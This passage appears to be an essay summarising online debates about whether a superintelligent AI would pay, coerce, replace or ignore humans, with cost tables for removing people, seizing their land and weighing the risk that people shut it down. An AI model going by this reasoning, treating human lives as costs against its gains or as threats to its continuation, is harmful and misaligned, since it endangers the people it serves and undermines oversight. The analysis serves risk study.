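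Sherrinford then imagines an evil Ricardo in a mirror universe, where the dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there will make. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted for them. In Ricardo's own example, a country that refuses to trade goes back to making its own cloth and wine, whereas in the mirror universe the alternative is death.

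This corrects Yudkowsky's explanation more than his conclusion. Sherrinford also thinks that Ricardo's conditions would probably not hold between humans and a superintelligence, and a year later still found the idea of trade between them "rather strange." But the correction shows that people would need property that others respect to do better than horses, since a horse that owned its pasture, and whose neighbours respected its ownership, could have lived there without working.

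Yudkowsky also mentions Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Sherrinford answers that Europeans could have become richer by trading peacefully, though perhaps not as rich as they became by taking the land, and that conquerors sometimes take both land and labour. In the comments on Lermen's post about comparative advantage, Lermen claimed that settlers had traded little with Native Americans. A commenter called this wildly mistaken, because colonists bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, wampum (shell beads) was legal currency in Massachusetts for a time, and tribes sold large areas of land. Lermen replied that the trade was still minor compared with the theft.

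Whatever the proportions, trade didn't prevent the theft. Colonists who wanted furs needed people who could hunt and prepare them, but those who wanted farmland could use it without its inhabitants. Being able to talk to each other helped the fur trade but did little to protect the inhabitants from colonists who wanted their land.

Unlike horses, people can learn to use new tools. Economists who expect human work to keep its value point to this ability, and add that people will own the AI systems and spend much of the profit on one another's services. The point about ownership doesn't apply to a superintelligence that owns itself. On the point about tools, a participant on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if AI could substitute perfectly for human workers and used fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to spend those resources on more AI. Another participant agreed but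 thought perfect substitution was a very big "if".

### The price of staying alive

A person's wage has to cover food, unless the person has some other way to eat. A body that runs on 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost 24 cents as electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is already more than the 19 cents an AI could pay for an eight-hour job if its machine time were worth one cent a second.

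The difference is much larger once the land used to grow the food is counted. Suppose a field turns 0.5 percent of its sunlight into food, while solar panels would turn 20 percent into electricity. The land that feeds one person at 100 watts could then supply 4,000 watts of electricity, worth $9.60 a day. If half the population works, each worker's labour has to be worth at least $19.20 a day to cover the food, before counting housing, heating and clean water. An AI that could take the land at no cost would do so if each worker's labour was worth less to it than that.

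A farmer with enough land to live on can accept a job that pays 19 cents, because the wage is extra, but someone who owns nothing needs a wage that covers the full cost of living. People's property therefore makes their labour cheaper for the AI to hire, but it is also what the AI would gain by getting rid of them.

The minimum cost of keeping a person alive could fall. If an AI could turn electricity into food at 10 percent efficiency, a person would need 1,000 watts, or $2.40 worth of electricity a day. But better technology might reduce the cost of running an AI even faster. A participant in the discussion about the value of human labour suspected that there are harder limits on how far the cost of keeping a human alive can fall.

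### Pay, compel, replace or ignore

An AI that could overpower people would have at least four ways to deal with them. All of these except ignoring people have set-up or running costs that are easy to overlook.

| Choice | Instruction | Checking | Enforcement | Upkeep | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | Yes | A remedy for bad work | Part of the wage, unless people feed themselves | Finding workers and agreeing on terms |
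| Compel | Yes | Yes, and usually more | Guards and punishments | Food and shelter | Subduing people |
| Replace | Only for machines | Only for machines | None once people are gone | Power and repairs for machines | Removing people and building machines |
| Ignore | None | None | Protection from interference | None, but people keep their land and energy | None |

A forced worker needs as many instructions as a paid one. A prisoner digging a trench has to know where to dig and how deep, and someone has to check the trench afterwards. The checks may have to be more frequent, because a forced worker has little reason to do the job well. Frequent checks may take little effort for digging, but it is much harder to tell whether a captive engineer is trying to solve a problem.

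The AI would need 28.8 seconds of machine time to do the eight-hour job itself. A paid worker's wages are worth 5 seconds of that time. Forcing someone to do the job would require 9 seconds' worth of resources: 3 for extra checks, 4 for guards and 2 for food. The AI could also do the job itself and seize the land and energy that the worker lives on, worth 12 seconds a day. Removing the person and building on the land would require a one-time 20,000 seconds, or about 5.5 seconds a day at 10 percent annual interest. The table shows the AI's daily gain compared with leaving the person alone and doing the job itself.

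| Choice | Instruction and checking cost 10 seconds | They cost 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Compel | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| Replace | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the time needed for instruction and checking makes the AI switch from paying people to replacing them. It doesn't make force more attractive compared with payment, because the extra 10 seconds reduce the gain from both equally. Force beats payment only if the guards, extra checks and food cost less than the wage, which with these figures means a wage above 9 seconds.

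If the land and energy were worth only 4 seconds a day, the AI would lose 1.5 seconds a day by replacing people. If instructing people also took more time than it saved, the AI would ignore them. Communication barriers are therefore most dangerous for people who have something the AI wants and can use without them.

The choice depends on several assumptions about the AI's technology:

| Question | Favours replacing people | Favours paying them |
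|---|---|---|
| What can machines do? | All human work with fewer resources, including those needed to build the machines | Most of it, but some jobs still take people fewer resources |
| Is machine time scarce? | No, the AI can add machines cheaply | Yes, and it has better uses |
| What would seizing human resources cost? | Much less than they are worth | More than they are worth, or more than getting resources elsewhere |
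| How soon would replacements be ready? | Almost at once | After years of construction |

In Econlib's example, a radiologist keeps some of her work because the computing power needed to do it could diagnose thousands of other scans. This is a good reason for an AI to hire her if machine time is scarce, but not to let her keep the electricity she uses at home if it could power more machines.

### The costs of removing people

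Replacing people takes time, even after an invention makes it possible. Farmers needed roads, trucks and combine harvesters before they could do without horses, and Lowenstein thinks much of this was not in place until after the war. An AI would presumably build faster, but it would still need mines, factories and power stations, which people run today. One LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI might be able to defeat humanity before it could cheaply do all of humanity's work. Such an AI would have a reason to keep people working, though not necessarily to pay them. If replacements took five years to build, paying a worker during those years would gain the AI about 6,900 seconds of machine time, even with the higher communication cost in the table.

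People might also fight back, which would make them harder to remove but also dangerous to leave alone. Another commenter thought the AI should compare its gain from trade with the risk that people would shut it down or build a rival. An AI that expected a one percent chance of losing everything might give up a lot of useful labour to avoid that risk.

A deal could make removing people take less effort, even if they produce nothing for the AI. Grace gives the example of ants that leave a house when asked, and people could similarly agree to leave land that an AI wants. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 seconds in the earlier example would go into overcoming a person's resistance, and the person would leave in exchange for goods that take the AI 5,000 seconds to provide. The AI saves 7,000 seconds, minus the time needed to reach the agreement. It can therefore spend far more time explaining this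 deal than explaining a day's work, and it has to reach the agreement only once.

However, the person would need somewhere else to live. An AI that wanted all the land and sunlight would have to provide a habitat, and the cost would reduce its gain from the deal. People with little ability to resist would have little to bargain with. A commenter on Lermen's post noted that the AI's offer might shrink to a painless death for those who didn't fight.

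One commenter noted that Earth has only about 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass and energy, so people might gain time if Earth were slightly harder to take apart than everything else. But a superintelligence built on Earth would start with the resources around it, and would use some of them to reach the asteroids.

### Sparing people without buying from them

Several commenters on the sunlight essay thought it overlooked reasons an AI might spare people other than the value of their work. One pointed to arguments by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a superintelligence might care about people at least a little. Another noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Yudkowsky's point was narrower, that great wealth doesn't make someone pay for a goal they have no interest in, which leaves open whether an AI would have any interest in people.

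A little concern for humans might not be enough to keep them alive. If an AI would pay up to $1 to keep someone alive but the person's habitat cost $2, it would let the person die. Wei Dai, another commenter, warned that an AI with a faint wish to protect weak creatures could also have a faint wish to watch its enemies suffer.

Gwern imagined a superintelligence reminding people that they had set aside only a few low-value pieces of land as national parks. Someone replied that Earth probably makes up no more of the planets' mass than parks do of Earth's land. This seems right, since Earth has about 0.2 percent of that mass. But people usually choose land for parks partly because they don't need it for much else, and an AI might need Earth for its first factories.

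An AI might also spare people to protect its reputation with other AIs. The commenter avturchin compared humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. Its owner might keep it in case someone else turns out to value it highly, and because destroying it could discourage others from trusting the owner with their own art. An AI that killed the people who made it might look like a bad partner to any superintelligence it met later. Another participant objected that such an AI would see people as a kind of rock, unable to negotiate, so destroying them would betray nobody. Even if avturchin is right, the AI's trading partners would be other AIs, and it could keep people alive without giving them jobs.
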